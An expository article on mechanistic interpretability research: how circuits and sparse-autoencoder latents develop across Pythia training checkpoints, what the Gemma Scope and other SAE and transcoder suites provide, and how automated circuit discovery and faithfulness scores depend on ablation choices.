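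The third study tested whether models do better on terms that appear more often in their training data. One task was arithmetic, such as "What is 24 times 18?" For each first number, the researchers averaged the model's accuracy over all second numbers from 1 to 50, then compared this average with how often the first number had occurred in the training data up to the checkpoint being tested. For trivia questions, they similarly counted the passages that contained all the important names in a question and its answer. A correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after step 65,000 in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, and was largely absent from the smaller ones. These were the deduplicated models, still on their first pass through the data, so a second pass over the same text can't be the cause.

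Biderman and colleagues call this a "significant phase change", which may be too strong. The models with fewer than 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly, even with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt. A model that gets almost everything wrong can't do much better on common terms than on rare ones, so some of the change may reflect when the larger models became able to do the tasks at all.

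### Following circuits through training

Unlike these studies, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked inside the models, starting from circuits already known in GPT-2 small. The team studied IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and a task in which the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Michael Hanna had already worked on greater-than, and another author, Stella Biderman, led the Pythia project.

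Path patching is too slow to search for circuits at 154 checkpoints of several models. Tigges and colleagues therefore estimated the importance of each connection from gradients, which indicate how a small change in one part of the network would affect the output. The number of runs needed does not grow with model size. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They searched for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and measured only performance in the two larger ones.

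Models of different sizes acquired the same abilities after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared in most of them soon after 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000, and name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Above a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On IOI, the two largest learned about as slowly as Pythia-160M, while those from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. Pythia has few checkpoints from this period. Only those at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 cover the range from 1 to 8 billion tokens, so researchers can't date these events very precisely.

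The functions lasted longer than the particular heads that performed them. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one, head 5.9, lost this behavior toward the end of training, as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

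To find out whether the method for IOI had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in the finished Pythia-160M, then measured its main links at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. To score the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers and divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating everything that feeds into the name movers. The scores for all the links stayed steady once the circuit had formed. They exceeded 70% for the name mover and copy suppression heads, which act directly on the output, and were generally above 50%, though a score of 50% still means that half of the effect comes from components outside the identified circuit.

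This affects how much weight to give a list like the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. If other models behave like Pythia, such a list describes a model at one point in training, and somewhat longer training might have changed the list. The types of head and the order in which they act seem to stay the same for much longer.

Even the types of attention head differed somewhat between GPT-2 small and Pythia. Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance at IOI but improve Pythia's. When these heads act in Pythia, both names already have high scores, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred most often, "John", which is the wrong answer. Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads, though the larger Pythia models do.

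Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more than one way, might show less stability. They also studied only one family of models. This limitation is more serious than usual because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, which could partly explain the similar timing across sizes. The concern is weaker for induction heads, because earlier research had found them forming at about the same stage in other models.

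### Following latents through training

An SAE latent is harder to follow through training than an attention head. Head 4.6 is the same component at every checkpoint, even if its function changes. But if a researcher trains a separate SAE on each checkpoint, latent 500 in one SAE has no particular connection to latent 500 in the next.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the part of Pythia-160M that turns final vectors into token scores. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints could reconstruct each of them, but used far more latents at a time, which makes the result harder to interpret. A dictionary of latents trained on all the checkpoints together avoided both problems but needed many more parameters.

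Such joint training is the idea behind the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE. A researcher runs the same text through several checkpoints, and the crosscoder combines all their activations at a token into a single list of latent strengths, f. From this list it reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint c separately, as

W_c f + b_c,

where W_c holds the directions of the latents in that checkpoint and b_c is a constant. A latent therefore has one strength at each token, but its own direction in every checkpoint. Training penalizes long directions, so a latent's direction shrinks almost to nothing in checkpoints where it isn't useful. By plotting the length of the direction over time, the researcher can see when the latent came into use.

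Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each. Some latents existed before any training. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, close to when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear. The directions of most latents also changed sharply at that point, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions.

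Most of the latents that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a latent that formed at step 1,000, which could last for at most 66%, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later. More complex latents tended to peak later, based on 100 latents that the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated for complexity. The correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

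Ge and colleagues dated induction much later than Tigges and colleagues did. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that respond to a repeated pattern mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two results need not conflict, because a head that can continue any repeated pattern might exist long before the model has separate latents for particular kinds of repetition. A claim about when a model "learned induction" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies heads or latents.

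Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, had tried a different way of keeping latents comparable. They trained one SAE per checkpoint, starting each from the previous one's weights so that latent 500, for example, might represent the same feature throughout. In the deduplicated Pythia-410M, latents for single tokens such as "century" were present from the start, and latents for broader concepts developed later. They also applied the method to versions of GPT-2 for which Stanford researchers had saved checkpoints.

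To measure how a latent forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most strongly at the end of training. They then went back through the checkpoints and calculated

M(t) = (average similarity among the 25 vectors at step t) − (average similarity among random vectors at step t).

The vectors are the model's own activations, so the measure doesn't depend on the earlier SAEs in the chain. For most latents M rose smoothly, and Xu and colleagues concluded that latents usually form gradually. This need not conflict with the turning point at step 1,000, because Ge and colleagues found that although most latents start forming around then, some reach their peak quickly and others take a long time.

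Ge and colleagues also tested what the latents do for the model. In Pythia-160M, they estimated how much each latent contributed to subject-verb agreement, induction and IOI, then ablated either the most important latents or all the others. They reported causal links between the development of latents and the model's performance. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, concentrated on subject-verb agreement, the ability involved in the cabinet example, and on the stage of training at which each latent matters for it. Pythia-1B's accuracy on a standard test of it rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. They trained a crosscoder on three checkpoints, which they label 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. (The last is the end of training. They seem to have counted 2 million tokens per step,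 which gives 286 billion where EleutherAI gives 300 billion.)

For each latent, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much worse the model would do at agreement without it at each of the three checkpoints, then expressed the three effects as shares of their total. A latent that detects the word fragment "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most at the first checkpoint. One that detects prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Latents for particular fragments and words generally gave way to latents for grammatical classes, and this continued long after accuracy stopped improving at 4 billion tokens, so an accuracy curve alone would not have shown it. However, they labeled the latents by hand, which they admit is partly subjective, and found those from early checkpoints especially hard to interpret.

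They estimate that training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. EleutherAI used 64 A100s to train the model itself. Small groups can afford to study training this way only because someone else has already paid for the training and saved the checkpoints.

### Which Pythia, and which Pile?

Researchers can compare these findings only if "Pythia-160M" refers to the same model in every paper, and in early 2023 it didn't. On January 20, EleutherAI renamed all the models because the old names left out some of the parameters. Pythia-125M became Pythia-160M, and Pythia-13B became Pythia-12B. On March 31, it replaced the weights of the whole suite with those from a second set of training runs. The new names had referred to the old weights for ten weeks, so "Pythia-160M" could refer to different networks in a study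 from February and one from May.

EleutherAI retrained the suite to make it more consistent. Three of the sizes, including 160M, had used batches twice as large as the others, and the two largest models had followed a different learning-rate schedule. The first version also lacked the checkpoints before step 1,000. Biderman and colleagues reran all their analyses on the new models, and reported that the changes had no significant effect on their findings. That is only partly reassuring for interpretability, since two models can get the same benchmark scores with different heads in the same roles. (How much the weights vary between training runs is a separate question, for which researchers later trained additional Pythia models with new seeds, the PolyPythias.)

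The confusion probably did little lasting damage. The studies of circuits and latents described above all came after the change, and any study that uses a checkpoint from before step 1,000 must be about the second version. EleutherAI also kept the original weights available under separate names, such as *pythia-1b-v0* (2023). Researchers still have to specify whether they used the standard or the deduplicated model, because each size comes in both. In November 2023 EleutherAI added two sizes to the original eight, with 14 million and 31 million parameters, because researchers had asked for them, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's changelog.

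Pythia's training data, the Pile, has not stayed as available as the model weights, because its public host withdrew it after a copyright complaint. In July 2026, the model card for the smallest model, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, still directed readers to the dataset's official website and a community mirror, but those directions had not been revised, so they are poor evidence that either link works.

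EleutherAI put the deduplicated text on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, already split into tokens. It advised researchers to download this copy to preserve the order in which the models saw the text. Reassembling the files takes more than a day. Researchers who need the exact contents of a batch may also need to check the tools and data. In Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, one user proposes a correction to the instructions on how the batch viewer numbers the data, and another reports that the shuffled dataset lacks the tokens that mark the end of a document.

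Some studies need Pythia's original training text more than others. Ge and colleagues took their activations from SlimPajama instead, and researchers studying circuits usually write their own prompts, but the memorization and term-frequency studies would be impossible without the original text. Bayazit and colleagues still used 400 million tokens of the Pile in 2025. As of July 2026, EleutherAI's model card listed all 154 checkpoints per model for download, under a license that allows almost any use, and Hugging Face counted about 526,000 downloads of Pythia-70M in a month.

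Researchers who want both checkpoints and openly published data can now also use OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI first released in 2024 along with its training data, Dolma. The institute has since released OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 on similar terms. Tigges and colleagues left OLMo out of their 2024 study because some checkpoints were still missing. A year later, Bayazit and colleagues used it alongside Pythia and BLOOM, an older multilingual family. They chose Pythia for its frequent early checkpoints, OLMo for its longer training and BLOOM for its languages. OLMo-1B's checkpoints extend to 3 trillion tokens, ten times as far as Pythia's. The shift toward more abstract grammatical latents appeared in OLMo too, and it continued well past the point where Pythia's training ends.

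## What did Gemma Scope add by releasing tools with the model?

Researchers who traced latents through Pythia's training had to train their own SAEs or crosscoders first. Unlike the attention heads of GPT-2 small, their latents also had no standard numbers. Google DeepMind dealt with both problems for its Gemma 2 models by publishing a large set of trained SAEs, announced on July 31, 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope*, which followed in August, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argued that the cost of training a full set of SAEs was holding back research outside industry. Their team included Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who had both worked on GPT-2 small.

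### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE receives a vector x that the model has computed at one token, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its encoder converts x into a list of latent strengths, f, and its decoder converts f into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The approximation is a constant, b_dec, plus each active latent's direction (a column of W_dec) multiplied by its strength. The list f is much longer than x. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers and even the smallest SAEs have 16,384 latents, but nearly all the strengths are zero at any given token.

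Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation, and λ is the price of using one more latent.

Suppose that x has only two numbers and that the SAE has three latents. Their directions are (1, 0) for plural nouns, (0, 1) for locks and doors, and (0.6, 0.8) for the word "keys". At the token "keys", let x be (3.5, 4). The SAE can reproduce x exactly with the plural latent at strength 3.5 and the lock latent at 4. Or it can use the "keys" latent alone at strength 5.3, which gives (3.18, 4.24) and a squared error of 0.16. If λ is 0.5, the two-latent solution costs 1.0 and the single latent costs 0.66, so training favors the single latent. If λ is 0.1, the costs are 0.2 and 0.26, and the two latents win. The researcher's choice of λ therefore influences which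 concepts the SAE appears to find. (Whether its latents reveal the model's own concepts is a question for a later section.)

JumpReLU decides which latents are active. It sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the toy SAE, let the encoder compare x with each latent's direction, with no added constant, so that it computes 3.5, 4 and 5.3 at "keys". With a threshold of 4.5, only the "keys" latent stays active. At "lamps", where x might be (5, 0), the encoder computes 5, 0 and 3, and only the plural latent stays active. (A real SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.)

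Many earlier SAEs used an ordinary ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero. With a ReLU, the "keys" latent would be wrongly active at "lamps", with a strength of 3. Subtracting 3 from its value would prevent that, but would also cut its strength at "keys" from 5.3 to 2.3. JumpReLU avoids this because it determines whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. TopK, a rival design, also avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the largest values at every token.

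Researchers usually judge an SAE by its sparsity and by how well it preserves the model's predictions. Sparsity is the average number of active latents per token, often written L0. To measure how well predictions are preserved, they replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, run the rest of the model, and see how much the loss rises. The loss at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the replacement lowers the probability of "are" from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss at that token rises by 0.22. Lieberum and colleagues averaged this increase over 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

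Improving one measure usually worsens the other, since an SAE with more active latents tends to reconstruct x better but is harder to read. SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than those on the output of attention heads or feed-forward networks, even when their relative errors were similar. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while a single component adds only a small part of it. They also say that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

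### What Google DeepMind could afford

Earlier public SAEs were mostly for small models. Joseph Bloom published a set for the residual stream of GPT-2 small in early 2024, OpenAI published another for the same model that June, and other researchers had trained SAEs on small Pythia models. Anthropic and OpenAI had also trained much larger SAEs, with up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4. But He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, note that each company covered only one layer, and outsiders could not run either model.

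Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of the 9B model. Each layer has SAEs for the attention heads' output, the feed-forward network's output and the residual stream. There are two sizes of SAE at each of these sites, which makes 408 SAEs. The main set also includes SAEs for three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model, and a few very wide ones with about a million latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of them at several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000. A researcher who cites a latent therefore has to specify the model, layer, site, width and sparsity as well as its number.

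The training took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Lieberum and colleagues also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Most of the SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, and an activation in the 9B model has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each. For one site in one layer, this comes to

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes,

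which would fill more than a hundred one-terabyte laptops. They kept the activations because they wanted to train several SAEs on the same data. Storing the data for 10 to 100 days cost less than a tenth as much as running the model over all the text once more.

Training a single SAE is much easier. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. A group that trains only one SAE can feed it activations as the model computes them, so it doesn't have to store them. It can also use less text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained some of its SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B on only 50 million tokens and used the published Gemma Scope SAEs as a reference. But small groups could hardly have produced SAEs for every layer, which researchers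 need to follow a computation from one layer to the next.

Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether SAEs trained on a base model work on its instruction-tuned version. For the 9B model, the base-model SAEs worked well, raising the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model itself.

### From latents to attribution graphs

An SAE shows which latents are present in an activation but not how the model computed them. The feed-forward networks are the main obstacle to tracing that computation, because each passes its input through thousands of neurons that seldom have a clear meaning. A transcoder replaces a whole feed-forward network. It uses the same equations as an SAE but predicts the feed-forward network's output, y, from its input, x. Training minimizes the difference between y and the prediction while keeping few latents active, as with an SAE.

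Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tried this on GPT-2 small. They picked latents at random from one layer and worked out from the circuit what each should respond to. They didn't look at any text that activated the latents, so that examples would not bias their reading of the circuit. For one latent, they predicted semicolons in parenthetical citations.

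To trace a whole computation, a researcher puts a transcoder in place of the feed-forward network in every layer. For one prompt, she then holds the attention weights fixed at the values that the original model computed, along with the scaling factors that normalize each vector. Every route from an earlier latent s to a later latent t is now linear, and the effect of s on t is

a_s × (e_t · J d_s).

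Here a_s is the strength of s, and d_s is the direction that s adds to the residual stream. The matrix J describes how that direction changes between s and t, including when attention heads move it to another token. The encoder direction e_t determines how strongly t responds to the result.

The cabinet prompt can illustrate this with invented numbers. If a latent for plural nouns has strength 4 at "keys" and the part in parentheses is 0.5, the latent adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the input of a "plural subject" latent at "cabinet". If other sources add 0.5, the total is 2.5, so a "plural subject" latent with a threshold of 1.5 becomes active. Without the plural noun, its input would be 0.5 and it would stay inactive.

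A program repeats this calculation backward from the most likely next tokens to build an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens, and its edges are the effects between them. It also needs error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The full graph is too big to read, so researchers then remove the weakest nodes and edges.

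In 2025, Michael Hanna, who had studied the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and his colleagues published Circuit-Tracer, a library for this. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used it with the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B to look for signs that code written by the model was wrong. The study ran on a single graphics processor, kept up to 8,192 latents per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. It applied the transcoders to the instruction-tuned model, although Lieberum and colleagues had trained them on the base model.

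Labeling the latents in such a graph takes time, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this. The researchers used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Miami is". A model might first work out "Florida" and then "Tallahassee", so a good graph should contain a group of latents for the state. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini described and grouped the latents. To compare the latents with the model's own neurons, the researchers had to collect example texts for each neuron, because Neuronpedia, a website where people browse latents, hosted such examples only for the transcoders.

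Because the attention weights are held fixed, an attribution graph shows what a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph for the "Mary" sentence would miss the step that decides between the two names. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes that step but leaves out the feed-forward networks.

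Gemma Scope's transcoders were also less accurate than its SAEs. At the same sparsity, they raised the loss more than SAEs trained on the feed-forward networks' output did. The opposite was true in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggested several possible explanations, including differences between the two models and errors in one of the implementations.

### Gemma Scope 2

The second release, on December 19, 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has tools for both the base and instruction-tuned models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the release. McDougall and Conmy had previously worked on copy suppression in GPT-2 small. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than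 a trillion parameters.

Every layer of every model now has a transcoder as well as SAEs. Some transcoders have a "skip" connection, which adds a term W_skip x to the prediction, so the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the feed-forward network's behavior. The skip connection made the predictions more accurate at the same sparsity. For the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base models' SAEs on conversations in which the Gemma models wrote the replies.

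The release also includes tools that span several layers. Crosscoders, which other researchers had used to compare Pythia checkpoints, here combine activations from four layers of one model. Cross-layer transcoders read the input of one feed-forward network and help predict the output of that network and all later ones. If several layers each compute part of the same thing, one cross-layer latent can represent it in place of a chain of latents. When McDougall and colleagues compared the graphs for one prompt in the instruction-tuned 1B model, those from cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the total effect. However, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders.

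*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, used the new transcoders to study whether a model can report that somebody has inserted a concept into its activations. The researchers identified 200 candidate "gate" latents that push the model toward answering "No". They also found hundreds of thousands of latents that carry evidence of the inserted concept, but each contributes very little, so there may be no short list of components like the one for IOI.

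By the time it released Gemma Scope 2, the team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, though it hoped that others would find the tools useful. In the technical paper, the team is likewise more enthusiastic about large circuits and debugging strange behavior than about new SAE designs. Outside researchers received a far more complete set of tools just as the team with the most experience building them was turning to other work.

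### A study that trained no SAEs

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, independent researcher Ruhaan Chopra (2026) used the second release to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Chopra trained four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy had 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000 each. Chopra downloaded SAEs of three widths for layers 7, 13 and 22 and left them unchanged.

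At intervals during training, Chopra ran the original model and the fine-tuned copy on the same test examples and measured the cosine similarity of their activations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After training on logical inference, the average similarity at layer 22 was 0.960. But when Chopra passed the same activations through the widest SAE, with 262,144 latents, the similarity between the two models' latent strengths was 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509, possibly from an SAE of a different width.) At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the latents.

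To find the latents responsible, Chopra then identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, nudged the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. Neuronpedia already had descriptions of these latents, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted them into seven categories, such as code, reasoning and safety. Some of the latents that switched had no obvious connection to the task.

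Chopra takes the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 as evidence of a large change that is hard to see in the raw activations. Part of the gap probably comes from the SAE itself, because a small change in x can push a latent across its threshold. In the toy SAE above, if fine-tuning moves x at "keys" from (3.5, 4) to (4.6, 4), the two vectors have a similarity of 0.99. But the plural latent, which was zero, now exceeds the threshold of 4.5, and the similarity between the lists of latent strengths falls to 0.79. The raw activations also differ more than a similarity of 0.960 might suggest, since it corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Random changes of the same size would give a baseline for how much the latents should be expected to change.

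The latents are still informative despite their thresholds. At layer 22, training on mathematics changed the activations more than safety training did (similarities of 0.968 and 0.980), yet the latents changed by about the same amount (0.708 and 0.707). Safety training must therefore have moved the activations in directions to which the latents are more sensitive. At layer 7, safety training changed the latents slightly less than either logical inference or mathematics did, so the similarity scores don't support Chopra's conclusion that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers.

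Whether or not its conclusions hold, this is the kind of study that Lieberum and colleagues wanted to make possible. Chopra had to train only four copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, on a few thousand examples in total.

### Suites for other models

Zhengfu He and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, released Llama Scope a few months after the first Gemma Scope. It has 256 SAEs and transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in two widths at each of four sites in all 32 layers. The team included Wentao Shu and Xuyang Ge, who later trained crosscoders on Pythia. A university group could evidently produce a full suite for one model of moderate size, though not on the scale of Gemma Scope. They hoped their SAEs would become a "common language" for interpretability researchers.

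Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of 544 residual-stream SAEs covering every layer of seven of its own models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The release has no transcoders. The team presented SAEs as practical tools for developing models, while Google DeepMind was moving away from research on them. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team suppressed a strongly active latent for Chinese text, and the model then answered in English.

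| Suite | Models | Sites in each layer | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | attention, feed-forward, residual stream | 2B only |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | attention, feed-forward, residual stream | yes |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | all five sizes of Gemma 3 | attention, feed-forward, residual stream | yes |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | residual stream | no |

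Individual researchers have filled some of the gaps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists transcoders by Hanna for four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and another researcher's cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna's have 163,840 latents per layer, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used them. One developer trained an SAE on each of the 64 layers of the newer Qwen3.8-27B and published them as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens, all related to programming, while those in Gemma Scope were trained on at least 4 billion tokens of general text.

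The suites for Gemma and Llama were trained on text, which limits their use for studying images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transcoders its researchers trained themselves for Gemma 3 4B. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), researchers trained SAEs on one layer of a small Gemma 4 model, using activations from 50,000 images.

No comparable suite for Gemma 4 seems to exist. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation page offered tools only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Many researchers still have not moved to Gemma 3. *CodeCircuit*, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* and the study that trained SAEs on 50 million tokens are all from 2026 and used Gemma 2 2B, which was by then two generations old. As with GPT-2 small, the tools and earlier results probably mattered more to these researchers than having the latest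 model.

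## Does using the same model make two studies comparable?

Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same 124 million parameters, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same numbering of components. "Head 9.9" therefore refers to the same attention head in every study that uses these weights. The numbering is arbitrary, because shuffling the twelve heads in a layer, along with their weights, would not change what the model computes.

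A standard strain gives geneticists something similar. Each gene has a known place on a chromosome, so another laboratory can find the same gene and disable it. A gene's location is also useful outside the strain, since related species often have a recognizable version of the gene. By contrast, there is no reason to expect head 9.9 in Pythia-160M to do the same job as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small.

Researchers who use the same model file also still design most of the experiment themselves, including the prompts, the values they substitute for ablated activations, the scoring method and the software settings. Even GPT-2 small's accuracy at IOI depends on such choices. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports 92%, and a 2026 study reports 79.7%.

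### Known circuits as an answer key

Researchers who study the same model can refer to the same components, which lets them check a new method against an old result. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits and tested whether their program could recover circuits that people had found by hand.

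Their algorithm, ACDC, works on edges, the connections through which one component's output becomes part of a later component's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if one counts each head's three inputs separately. Two of these determine where the head attends, and the third determines what it copies. ACDC starts at the output and works backward. It replaces the signal on one edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as an IOI sentence with three different names, and removes the edge permanently if

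D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, circuit so far) < τ.

D is the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for each possible next token and q is the reduced model's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and removing the first edge changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, D rises from 0 to 0.037. ACDC would discard the edge at a threshold τ of 0.0575 but keep it at 0.004.

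Conmy and colleagues used thresholds close to both of these on IOI. With the higher one, ACDC took eight minutes to produce a circuit with nine heads, all of them among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. On greater-than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. These edges cover all five types of component in that circuit.

ACDC recovered only part of each hand-made circuit, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, overstates the result when it describes it as the automatic rediscovery of "complete circuits". ACDC found nine of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the greater-than circuit. The nine heads don't include the negative name movers. With the lower threshold, ACDC did find these, but it also kept heads that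 Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Either the algorithm was wrong about those heads or Wang and colleagues had missed them, and comparing the two circuits can't show which.

To compare ACDC with two older methods, Conmy and colleagues calculated how well each separated the edges in the hand-made circuit from all the others. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is about chance. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and head importance scoring estimates each component's effect from gradients. For IOI, the results depended on whether the methods tried to preserve all the model's predictions (measured by KL divergence) or only the logit difference between the two names:

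| What the method optimized | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

Both rows use the same model, task and answer key, but the ranking is reversed. Conmy and colleagues also tested replacing activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, and ACDC's score with KL divergence fell from 0.869 to 0.539.

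The "ground truth" circuits that Conmy and colleagues used to score methods are partly guesswork, and they acknowledge that these aren't fully reliable. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues had described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues linked every member of one class to every member of the next, which came to 1,041 edges. For greater-than, they found that the early connections in the original circuit would make up more than half of its edges, and substituted a simpler set as a compromise. Their version of the IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11 on the same sentences. Variengien, who had worked on the original circuit, thought it was one of the best small sets of paths to look at, but that many more paths matter that nobody can describe succinctly. A method that found some of those paths would get a lower score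 for including them.

This problem arises even in a network whose workings are completely known. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from code, without any training. One of them takes a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". Its answer key includes an edge that carries each letter's position to an attention head. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, pointed out that whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. Replacing its signal with zeros removes the position information, so the circuit needs the edge. The signal from another list carries the same position information, so swapping it in changes nothing and the edge can be left out.

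Conmy and colleagues had built the answer key using zeros but ran the main test with values from other lists, and ACDC scored only 0.679 and 0.200 on the two networks. When Miller and colleagues made the ablation consistent between the key and the methods, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. Even in a fully understood network, then, the correct circuit depends on the ablation used.

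### One circuit, many scores

Faithfulness is measured by comparing a circuit with the full model, so it doesn't require an answer key. But Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies, including those on IOI and greater-than, and found that no two had measured the effect of components in the same way. Some replaced the output of whole heads, and others replaced the signal on single edges. They also differed in the replacement values, in the tokens at which they made the replacement, and in whether they damaged a run on a normal prompt or repaired a run on a corrupted one.

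For IOI, the formula is

faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100%.

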